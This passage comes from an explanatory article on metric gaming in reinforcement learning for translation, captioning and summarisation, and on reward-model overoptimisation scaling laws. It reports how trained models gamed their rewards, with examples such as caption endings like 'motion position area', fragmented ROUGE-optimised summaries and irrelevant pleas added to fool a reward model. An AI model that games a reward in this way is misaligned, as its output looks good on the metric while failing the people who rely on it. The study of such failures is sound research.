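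The weight of the word alignment term also matters. On the validation data, raising it from 0 to 5 recovered most of the overlap, increasing spBLEU from 12.9 to 18.3, and slightly raised xCOMET from 73.6 to 74.0. A weight of 20 increased spBLEU further to 19.7 but reduced xCOMET to 72.5, and a weight of 25 lowered both scores. Liu and colleagues chose 20 because it gave the best spBLEU, which they trusted more than learned metrics after training the model to optimize one of them.

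Across all 1,414 directions tested, training with the complete reward raised LLaMAX's spBLEU from 17.3 to 19.5 and its xCOMET from 65.0 to 71.3. The average score from an LLM judge, Gemini 3 Flash, rose from 57 to 67. Native speakers also compared translations from before and after training. From Azerbaijani to Portuguese, they preferred the trained model in 42% of cases and the original in 24%. From English to Kannada, the figures were 51% and 10%. The complete reward therefore produced real improvements, at least in these two directions.

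A small divergence remained where the model was already good before training. When Qwen3-8B, a general-purpose model, translated into English, its spBLEU fell from 29.2 before training to 28.6 after, while its xCOMET rose from 83.9 to 84.8. Its average spBLEU across all translation directions still rose because weaker directions gained more.

Liu and colleagues also tested SFT with the same complete reward. They sampled 32 translations per sentence from LLaMAX and trained it on the highest-scoring ones. SFT raised xCOMET by 2.3 points and spBLEU by 1.6, while GRPO raised them by 6.4 and 2.2. Once the reward covered the worst faults, reinforcement learning improved both the learned and the lexical metric more than SFT did.

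### BLEU under a CometKiwi reward

The collapse under MetricX involved many languages that LLaMAX translated poorly. In *MT-R1-Zero*, Feng, Cao and colleagues (2025) worked on English and Chinese, which models translate much better before reinforcement learning begins. They trained two sizes of the base model Qwen2.5 on about 13,000 examples, with BLEU, CometKiwi or their sum as the reward. None of their main runs used a KL penalty (β = 0). The table shows their English-to-Chinese results.

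| Reward | BLEU, 3B | CometKiwi, 3B | xCOMET, 3B | BLEU, 7B | CometKiwi, 7B | xCOMET, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 15.9 | 52.1 | 67.1 | 31.1 | 63.4 | 69.8 |
| BLEU | 33.7 | 60.6 | 65.7 | 40.1 | 64.6 | 70.2 |
| CometKiwi | 24.3 | 69.8 | 76.9 | 23.1 | 72.1 | 79.4 |
| BLEU + CometKiwi | 36.3 | 65.1 | 72.1 | 41.0 | 69.4 | 76.4 |

With CometKiwi as the only reward, the 7-billion-parameter model lost 8 BLEU points, about twice the drop that MBR decoding with COMET caused for Tower-v2 in the same translation direction. But the 3-billion-parameter model gained 8 points under the same reward, and the two models finished with almost the same BLEU score. From Chinese to English, CometKiwi training also raised the smaller model's BLEU, from 14.3 to 18.4, and lowered the larger model's, from 18.2 to 16.6.

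A plausible explanation is that CometKiwi training moved both models towards a similar way of translating that scores about 23 or 24 BLEU on this test. For the weaker model, correcting its many errors raised BLEU more than any differences in wording lowered it. Overlap also rose in the DQO experiments, where the starting model made many errors. Whether reinforcement learning lowers overlap therefore depends partly on how good the model was before training.

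Feng and colleagues did not regard the lower BLEU score as a fault because, in their view, CometKiwi gives higher scores to translations that keep the meaning even when the wording differs from the reference, while BLEU encourages literal ones. In Chinese-to-English translation, training the larger model with BLEU as the only reward raised its BLEU score by 5.3 points but lowered its CometKiwi and xCOMET scores by 2.9 points each.

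In *Translation with Thought*, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2026) interpreted the same kind of divergence the opposite way. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 20,000 sentence pairs from fields including law, medicine, science and fiction, and tested five rewards. When they rewarded only COMET or only CometKiwi, BLEU fell quickly while the learned score stayed high. They concluded that the model was gaming the metric by writing vague paraphrases or copying words from the source. When they added BLEU to the reward, lexical and learned scores rose together.

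Ye and colleagues infer metric gaming from the divergence, but the same curves would appear if the model had started writing sound translations in different words. They also write that translation quality improved under every reward in these experiments, defining quality as the average of BLEU, COMET and CometKiwi. This average can rise while BLEU falls, and because it includes the metric being optimized, it can't show whether the translations got better.

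Quality estimators often give copied source text a high score, so a reward like CometKiwi could plausibly encourage copying. But large-scale copying doesn't fit Feng and colleagues' results. A model that mostly copied English would score almost nothing against Chinese references, as LLaMAX did after it collapsed, but their CometKiwi-trained model scored 23.1. Copying occasional words, such as technical terms, could explain part of the loss.

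Vague paraphrase is harder to test because a vague translation can have the same BLEU score as a precise one in unusual wording. Kovacs and colleagues found that selecting Chinese-to-English translations with MetricX made them more fluent but less accurate. This gives the explanation some support, although the effect came from selection, not training. Translators could settle the question by marking accuracy errors in outputs from a model trained with COMET and from the same model trained with both COMET and BLEU.

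The models in these experiments also write out their reasoning before translating, but that does not seem to cause the gaming. Feng and colleagues got nearly the same scores when they trained a model to translate without reasoning. *GRRM* (2026) describes a reward model that failed badly under GRPO both with and without reasoning, particularly for translation out of English. Other rewards did not fail this way in the same experiments, so the weakness lay in the reward model.

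### When overlap rises without a lexical reward

Garcia-Estrada, Escolano and Fonallosa (2026), in *Reference-Free Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning for MT*, kept lexical metrics out of the reward. They fine-tuned the 600-million-parameter and 1.3-billion-parameter versions of NLLB. The reward was the average of CometKiwi and LaBSE, which measures how similar the embeddings of the source and the output are. Training required only source sentences, without reference translations.

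Overlap, measured by chrF++, still rose in all 13 target languages for both model sizes after training on about 1,000 sentences per language, with gains of between 0.1 and about 5 points. This is stronger evidence than a similar rise under a BLEU reward, because chrF++ was not part of the training objective.

In a blind comparison of 50 pairs per language, annotators preferred the trained model for Traditional Chinese by 68% to 8%. They had no significant preference for Turkish, Bengali or Polish, where chrF++ overlap scores had risen by 2 points or less.

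These models differed from LLaMAX and Qwen2.5 in ways that may have protected them. NLLB is a dedicated translation model, and the researchers updated only a small set of added weights. Changing the KL penalty's β from 0 to 0.05 changed chrF++ by at most 0.6 points in the two languages tested. Ye and colleagues also found little effect in that range, where their finished system scored between 29.7 and 30.8 BLEU. Both tests used rewards that had not caused a collapse, so they don't show whether a much stronger penalty could have prevented the LLaMAX model's collapse.

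In a longer run, Garcia-Estrada and colleagues trained on 10,000 English news sentences for 10,000 steps, and chrF++ for Tibetan fell below 2. They suggest that the advantage formula caused the failure. As training progressed, the rewards within each group became almost identical, so their standard deviation approached zero. Dividing by it turned tiny differences into large updates, which pushed the model into producing nonsense. Stopping at the best checkpoint avoided the problem, and in the shorter run the smaller model had gained 3 points in Tibetan. Unstable training can therefore cause a sudden loss of overlap even if the model has not found a way to exploit the reward.

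The lexical and learned scores occasionally diverged the other way. For Belarusian, the smaller model's chrF++ rose by 0.55 while its COMET-22 score fell slightly, even though half of the reward came from CometKiwi, a close relative of COMET-22. For Yoruba, the larger model gained 0.1 points of chrF++ while its COMET-22 score fell, and the researchers suspected gaming, which the chrF++ gain alone would not have revealed.

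### Does adding BLEU cure the gaming?

A hybrid reward raises BLEU, but that alone is weak evidence of better translation, because the model is trained to raise BLEU. In the earlier example with 20 candidates, the learned score was the sum of quality and an overrated style that lowered the lexical score. This table shows the results of selecting by the sum of both scores instead of by the learned score alone. The last column shows what the gain in quality would be if readers liked the style as much as the learned score rewards it.

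| Selected with | Learned score | Lexical score | Quality, if the style is worthless | Quality, if readers value the style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned score | +2.64 | −0.26 | +1.32 | +2.64 |
| Sum of both | +2.41 | +0.19 | +1.74 | +2.41 |

If the style is worthless to readers, adding the lexical score raises the gain in quality by a third and reduces the exaggeration without removing it. If readers value the style, the same change makes the translations slightly worse. The automatic scores are identical in both cases, so a developer who sees the two scores rise together can't tell which case applies.

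GRPO's advantages depend only on differences within a group of samples, so when two metrics are added together, the one that varies more has more influence on the update. If BLEU varies between 0.1 and 0.5 among the samples of one sentence while CometKiwi varies between 0.80 and 0.86, BLEU largely determines which samples the update favours. This may be why the combined reward in Feng and colleagues' experiments raised BLEU at least as much as a reward of BLEU alone. The combined reward also kept roughly 70% of the gain in CometKiwi and xCOMET when the larger model translated from English to Chinese, so the two targets were largely compatible.

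Results from translating structured documents also suggest that lexical rewards can raise learned scores. In *Structured Document Translation via Format Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a reward that computed chrF for each text element raised COMET more than any other reward tested, including a BLEU reward.

A hybrid reward can still leave the learned score exaggerated. *PEGRL* (Shen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3 models to translate a sentence and then edit their own draft. For Finnish and Turkish, the reward was the sum of CometKiwi and chrF++. The table compares some of the English-to-Finnish results on the WMT 2024 test. The second row is a larger model without this training, included to show a more ordinary improvement.

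| Model | chrF++ | CometKiwi | xCOMET |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 45.9 | 51.9 | 58.2 |
| Qwen3-14B | 49.0 | 60.4 | 66.8 |
| Qwen3-8B after PEGRL training | 49.0 | 67.9 | 76.5 |

Switching to the larger model and training the smaller one each raised chrF++ by 3.2 points. But training raised CometKiwi by 16.0 points and xCOMET by 18.3, while switching to the larger model raised them by 8.5 and 8.7. Some of the extra gain from training may reflect improvements that chrF++ doesn't capture. If those improvements don't account for all of it, the learned metrics overrate the trained model, even though its chrF++ score also rose.

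The Turkish results suggest that CometKiwi somewhat overrates the trained model. The 8-billion-parameter model matched DeepSeek-V3.2, a far larger system, on CometKiwi (68.1 for both), but was 4 points behind on xCOMET, which was not in the reward, and 8 points behind on chrF++. Two LLM judges preferred PEGRL's translations to those from ordinary GRPO training in all four directions tested, though one judge's margin from Chinese to English was only 459 to 453. These judgments support the training method but do not show that the model translates as well as its CometKiwi score implies.

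Ye and colleagues compared their finished system, TwT-14B, with two larger models, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1. They had trained TwT-14B on worked examples of reasoning, then with GRPO, using the sum of BLEU and COMET as the reward. On texts from the fields covered in training, its average of BLEU, COMET and CometKiwi was 66.6, against 66.2 for DeepSeek-V3 and 65.4 for DeepSeek-R1. Three professional translators then compared the systems' translations of 100 passages between Chinese and English. They preferred DeepSeek-V3 in 40.5% of comparisons and TwT-14B in 27.5%. Against DeepSeek-R1, the split was 47% to 41%, which could easily be due to chance.

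Two of the three scores in that average had been part of the reward. As with Shy-hunyuan-MT, TwT-14B's lead on automatic metrics did not appear in the human evaluation. The automatic average also covered German to English and more fields than the human evaluation, so the two are not exactly comparable. TwT-14B did beat TowerInstruct-13B, a translation model of similar size, by 54% to 30%. The hybrid reward therefore didn't prevent the system from being good, but it extended metric interference to BLEU.

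Adding chrF as a check after training on BLEU would help little, because both reward matching words and characters. It is more useful to add checks for specific faults to the reward, such as the wrong language or missing content, and leave lexical metrics out of it. BLEU or chrF can then still reveal a fault that nobody anticipated, and human judges can examine the cases where those scores fall. But a metric left out of the reward can easily influence training in other ways. Liu and colleagues kept spBLEU out of their reward but used it to choose which language directions to train on and how heavily to weight word alignment.

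## Does the same happen outside translation?

A translator has to convey everything in the source, so two good translations differ mainly in wording. People who caption a photograph or summarise an article also choose what to mention, so two good captions or summaries may share little content. In these tasks, a drop in overlap should therefore be even weaker evidence of lower quality than it is in translation. Researchers have optimised both captions and summaries for neural scores, and have optimised summaries for overlap too.

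### Image captions

*Fine-grained Image Captioning with CLIP Reward* (2022) describes an attempt to produce more detailed captions. The human captions in MS COCO, a standard dataset, usually mention only the most prominent objects, so a model trained to match them learns to leave out the rest. The researchers instead used a reward based on CLIP, a network trained on images and text from the web to give an image and a matching caption similar embeddings. The reward, CLIP-S, measures how similar the embeddings of the image and the generated caption are, so it needs no reference caption. CLIP wasn't trained on quality ratings, so CLIP-S isn't strictly a learned metric, but it plays the same role here.

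The researchers trained a model on the reference captions, then continued with reinforcement learning under various rewards. They measured overlap using CIDEr, which compares a caption's word n-grams with those of several references and gives rare n-grams more weight. The table shows CIDEr scores against COCO's own references and against detailed captions that annotators wrote for 1,000 images, covering the background, the objects and how the objects relate.

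| Reward | CLIP-S | CIDEr, COCO references | CIDEr, detailed references |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (reference captions only) | 0.758 | 110.3 | 13.5 |
| CIDEr | 0.759 | 124.9 | 12.8 |
| CLIP-S | 0.860 | 11.2 | 13.9 |
| CLIP-S and grammar | 0.793 | 71.0 | 19.3 |

Rewarding CLIP-S alone cut CIDEr on the COCO references by 90%. The gaming was obvious from the captions. The caption for a picture of parked aircraft ends with "terminal window motion position area motionn". All seven of the model's published captions end in a similar string containing "motion", "stance" or "position", whatever the picture shows. Like the hotel reviews that a translation model learned to write for BLEURT, these endings scored highly for many different inputs.

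To repair the grammar, the researchers trained a small network to tell reference captions from copies with words repeated, removed, inserted or shuffled. Adding its score to the reward eliminated the strings. The model regained 60% of its loss in CIDEr and kept a third of its gain in CLIP-S. The grammar network learned what good captions look like from the references and may also have rewarded resemblance to them, so the recovery doesn't show that gaming caused 60% of the loss.

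People then compared captions for 50 images. They preferred the repaired model to the one trained on CIDEr by 51% to 31%, although its CIDEr score was 54 points lower. They also preferred it to the model trained only on reference captions, by 49% to 42%, but that difference could be due to chance. The repaired model's lower overlap with the reference captions therefore seems to have done no harm. Nobody rated the captions with the garbled endings.

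With the detailed references, however, the model trained on CLIP-S alone had slightly more overlap than the model trained only on COCO captions, despite its garbled endings. Whether CLIP-S and CIDEr diverged therefore depended on what the reference writers chose to mention, and CIDEr did not reveal the garbling against the detailed references.

The researchers also report that a search system ranked the right image first for 35.8% of the repaired model's captions, compared with 29.5% of human ones. But the search system was itself a version of CLIP, so this is another case of metric interference.

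### Summaries optimised for ROUGE

Lexical metrics can be gamed too. The usual one for summaries is ROUGE. ROUGE-1 counts the words a summary shares with a reference summary, and ROUGE-L measures the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both. Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017), in *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, used ROUGE-L as the reward for summarising news articles. Training made a sampled summary more probable if it scored higher than the model's greedy output and less probable if it scored lower.

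Five people rated each summary of 100 articles from 1 to 10 for readability and relevance.

| Training | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference summaries | 38.30 | 35.49 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| ROUGE-L reward | 41.16 | 39.08 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Both | 39.87 | 36.90 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

The summaries that overlapped most with the references were the ones people liked least. One summary of an article about motor racing breaks down into fragments such as "To lead 2,000 laps. . In. . . And." It scored 50.0 on ROUGE-1, while the summary from the model trained only on references scored 41.6. The fragments probably raised the score because they added words that the reference was likely to contain, and ROUGE does not measure whether those words form sentences.

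Paulus and colleagues fixed this by combining two losses:

loss = γ · (reinforcement learning loss) + (1 − γ) · (loss on the reference summary)

They set γ to 0.9984, but γ also compensates for the different sizes of the two losses, so the second term is not necessarily negligible. That term is ordinary SFT, like the one in CPO's loss, and favours fluent sentences.

The experiment included no learned metric, so it shows gaming but not the divergence between learned and lexical metrics. Other researchers soon took up its lesson about readability. *Fast Abstractive Summarization with Reinforce-Selected Sentence Rewriting* (2018) excluded the scores of the model trained purely on ROUGE from its comparison because that model's summaries were so hard to read. *Multi-Reward Reinforced Summarization with Saliency and Entailment* (2018) kept the combined loss and added rewards for important content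 and logical consistency.

### A reward learned from human preferences

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, used a reward much closer to a translation metric. People compared pairs of summaries of Reddit posts, and the researchers trained a reward model to predict which summary people would prefer. The model took only the post and the summary as input, so it was a quality estimator. The researchers then used PPO with a KL penalty to train language models for a high reward.

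People preferred the summaries of the reward-trained 1.3-billion-parameter model to the human references 61% of the time. For a model ten times larger, trained only on references, the figure was 43%. Longer summaries explain some of the advantage, but adjusting for length lowered the preference for the reward-trained models by only about 5 points.

With greedy decoding, the reward-trained models wrote clearly better summaries than the models trained on references but had slightly lower ROUGE scores. With more random sampling, the reward-trained models had the higher ROUGE scores.

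ROUGE also became less informative after the training. When people compared two summaries from the 6.7-billion-parameter model trained on references, they preferred the one with the higher ROUGE score 57% of the time. For two summaries from the reward-trained model of the same size, they did so 50% of the time, no better than guessing. The reward model's agreement with people also fell, from 70% to 62%, but so did people's agreement with each other, from 71% to 60%. The reward-trained model's summaries were evidently harder to tell apart, which accounts for at least part of the decline in how often ROUGE and the reward model agreed with people.

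Stiennon and colleagues trained models against an earlier reward model with a range of KL penalties to see how far they could push the reward. Light optimisation improved the summaries, but stronger optimisation made them worse, until the reward model's predictions ran opposite to people's preferences. One heavily optimised model summarised a post about a broken fridge as "landlord stubbornly postponees gettin fridge repair despite tried reasonable compromise offer???", followed by a plea for help. It used nearly the same phrases for posts about gymnastics, a roommate and unemployment.

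A fault in the reward model may explain the pleas. In a separate test, a reward model of the same size compared reference summaries of embarrassing stories with copies that ended in an irrelevant "What should I do?" It scored the copies higher about 66% of the time.

The model that wrote about the fridge had moved much further from its starting point than a careful developer would allow. Its KL divergence was 250, compared with 14 and 18 for the final models. Stiennon and colleagues did not report ROUGE scores for the overoptimised models, so this part of the study shows gaming but not a divergence between learned and lexical metrics.

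When the researchers used ROUGE to pick the best of up to 2,048 samples, people's preference for the result peaked with fewer samples, and at a much lower level, than with any of three reward models. A reward model trained on human preferences can therefore withstand more optimisation than a lexical metric, although it also fails eventually.

### Rewards for factual consistency

A reward can also target a single fault. *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback* (Roit, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) aims for summaries that contain only what the article supports. The reward comes from an entailment classifier, a model that estimates whether one text follows from another. Like CLIP, the classifier was trained without quality ratings.

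They tested the method on XSum, a collection of BBC articles in which the opening sentence serves as the reference summary and the rest as the text to summarise. The opening sentence often contains facts missing from the rest. Earlier researchers had found that only 20% of the reference summaries follow from their articles, so a model that imitates these summaries learns to invent details.

The table compares four versions of an 11-billion-parameter model. One was trained only on references that passed the entailment check. Two were trained with reinforcement learning, one with a stronger KL penalty than the other. The last three columns show how often human raters judged a summary to be fully supported by the article, focused on the important content, and concise, respectively.

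| Summaries | Entailment score | ROUGE-1 | Supported | Important | Concise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on all references | 63.9 | 45.3 | 27.3 | 61.6 | 35.0 |
| Trained on filtered references | 74.5 | 43.8 | 31.3 | 61.3 | 34.3 |
| Reinforcement learning, strong penalty | 83.2 | 44.8 | 39.0 | 70.6 | 45.3 |
| Reinforcement learning, weak penalty | 94.7 | 41.8 | 56.6 | 78.0 | 61.0 |
| Human references | – | – | 23.6 | 62.6 | 30.3 |

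The model with the weak penalty lost 3.6 points of ROUGE-1, but people rated it best on all three measures. This is the clearest support outside translation for the interpretation that such losses are harmless. Unfaithful references explain the loss well, because raters found the references even less faithful than the starting model's summaries.

The classifier passed 94.7% of the summaries, while people accepted only 56.6%. But the gap was almost as large before training. During training, the classifier's pass rate rose by 31 points and the human acceptance rate by 29, so there was almost no metric gaming. With the strong penalty, the pass rate rose by 19 points and the acceptance rate by 12. Each human figure is based on 300 ratings and has a margin of error of about 5 points, so the comparison is approximate.

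Roit and colleagues examined 60 summaries whose entailment verdict changed during training. In 27, the model had dropped a detail, such as the reason for an arrest. In 13, it had replaced a specific claim with a broader one, such as saying that astronauts "returned to Earth" instead of "landed in Florida". Such changes reduce both overlap with a detailed reference and the risk of an error. They could become gaming if the model left out too much. A version with only 220 million parameters ended up writing summaries half as long as the references, but the larger models shortened theirs only slightly.

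The loss of overlap depended on both the training method and the data. Reinforcement learning with the strong penalty raised the entailment score nearly twice as much as filtering the references did, and lowered ROUGE-1 only a third as much. When the researchers applied the weak-penalty method to Reddit posts, ROUGE-1 fell only from 36.8 to 36.6. The starting model's summaries of those posts already had an entailment score of 94, so there was little to correct.

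### Why the true reward peaks and falls

Stiennon and colleagues saw summaries improve and then deteriorate, but collecting enough human ratings to trace such a curve precisely costs too much. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton replaced the human raters with a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model. They treated its scores as the true reward and used its preferences to train smaller proxy reward models, then optimised a language model against each proxy.

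They measured how far optimisation had moved the model by d, the square root of its KL divergence from the starting model. When they chose the best of n samples or used reinforcement learning, the true reward followed these formulas:

best of n: true reward = d · (α − β · d)

reinforcement learning: true reward = d · (α − β · log d)

The constants α and β depend on the proxy. In the first formula, α is the initial rate of improvement and β determines how soon errors in the proxy cancel it. The true reward peaks at d = α / (2β) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. Under reinforcement learning, the peak comes at d = e^(α/β − 1). The proxy's score rises throughout, roughly in proportion to d.

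For the best of n samples, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the true reward changes like this:

| Samples | d | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| 20 | 1.43 | 0.92 |
| 148 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

Most of the improvement comes from the first 20 samples, and the decline after the peak is slow. The OpenAI researchers chose the first formula using results for up to 1,000 samples and confirmed it with up to 60,000. Proxies that were larger or trained on more data gave a better true reward.

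Two of their other findings bear on the translation experiments. A 6-billion-parameter language model gained less true reward than a 1.2-billion-parameter one, but the gap between proxy and true reward was almost the same, so a larger share of the larger model's apparent gain was error. This fits the earlier calculation for selecting among candidates of nearly equal quality. They also found that a KL penalty had only the same effect as stopping training early. It did not improve the true reward at any given distance from the initial model, though this may depend on the training settings.

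*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports the same curve for methods such as DPO, which have no separate reward model. With GPT-4's preferences as the true reward, the reinforcement learning formula fitted the results with half the error of a quadratic curve. Correcting for output length did not prevent the decline.

Neither study measured overlap with a reference, so both show metric gaming but not the divergence between learned and lexical metrics. They used models as judges, but Stiennon and colleagues had already observed the same rise and fall with human judges.

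### More ratings and the limits of optimisation

Better training data should postpone the peak. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, worked out how much improvement a given amount of data can support. If people have made M comparisons between responses and optimisation moves the model by a KL divergence of K, the gain in true reward can't exceed:

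σ · √(2 · min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

Here σ is the spread of true reward among the possible responses, and p is the share of them that are relevant to a given prompt. Either K or M can limit the ceiling. A small K keeps the model too close to its starting point to favour the best responses strongly. If M is small, the model gets too little information about which responses are best, because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses and provide no information about any others. Once K exceeds log(1 + 2pM), moving the model further from its starting point can't raise the ceiling and risks overoptimisation.

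Because of the logarithm, doubling the data from 300,000 comparisons to 600,000 raises the ceiling by less than 3% if every response is relevant. The proof assumes that rewards are normally distributed and independent of one another, so comparing some responses reveals nothing about similar ones. Real reward models do generalise from the responses compared to similar ones.

The experiments nevertheless fitted the theory well. The researchers used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the judge and trained smaller proxies on 600 to 300,000 of its comparisons. For the smallest proxy, a curve based on √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the best true reward, while a straight line in M explained only 57.1%. A curve based on log M did almost as well, at 99.0%, and slightly better when the researchers added noise to the comparisons. Human ratings are noisy, so the exact formula remains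 uncertain, but the returns diminish quickly under either one. More ratings alone are therefore unlikely to stop developers from overoptimising a metric.

A developer would also like to know in advance how much people will benefit from optimising a particular metric. Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, estimate this from a small set of texts that several people have rated. For a small KL divergence K, they predict:

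gain in human rating ≈ A · √K + B · K

A is √2 times the covariance between the metric and the human ratings, divided by the metric's standard deviation. B corrects for the texts the metric scores highest. If they are worse than expected from the overall correlation, B tends to be negative and the gain levels off. With d = √K, the formula has the same form as OpenAI's for the best of n samples, with α as A and −β as B. The OpenAI researchers had to fit their constants to the results of optimisation, whereas Choi and colleagues estimate theirs beforehand.

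They estimated A and B from 30% of the texts in each dataset and predicted the effect of favouring high-scoring texts among the rest, up to K = 0.10. For summaries, the average gain was 0.215 points and the average prediction error was 0.017, or 0.031 without B. For WMT translations with MQM ratings, the gain was 0.85 and the error 0.085, or 0.130 without B. These tests used one human rater as the metric and the other raters' scores as the target. A person's errors may be quite unlike COMET's, so the translation result doesn't show that the method works for a learned metric. The method did work on summaries with GPT-4o as the judge, where the gain was 0.068 and the error 0.012.

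The method also covers only very weak optimisation. Picking the better of two samples usually produces a KL divergence of up to 0.19, which is already outside the tested range, and the translation experiments chose among 20 to 1,024 candidates. In a test with DPO training, the gain was about half of what ideal reweighting would have achieved at the same divergence, and it was measured with another reward model rather than human judgments.
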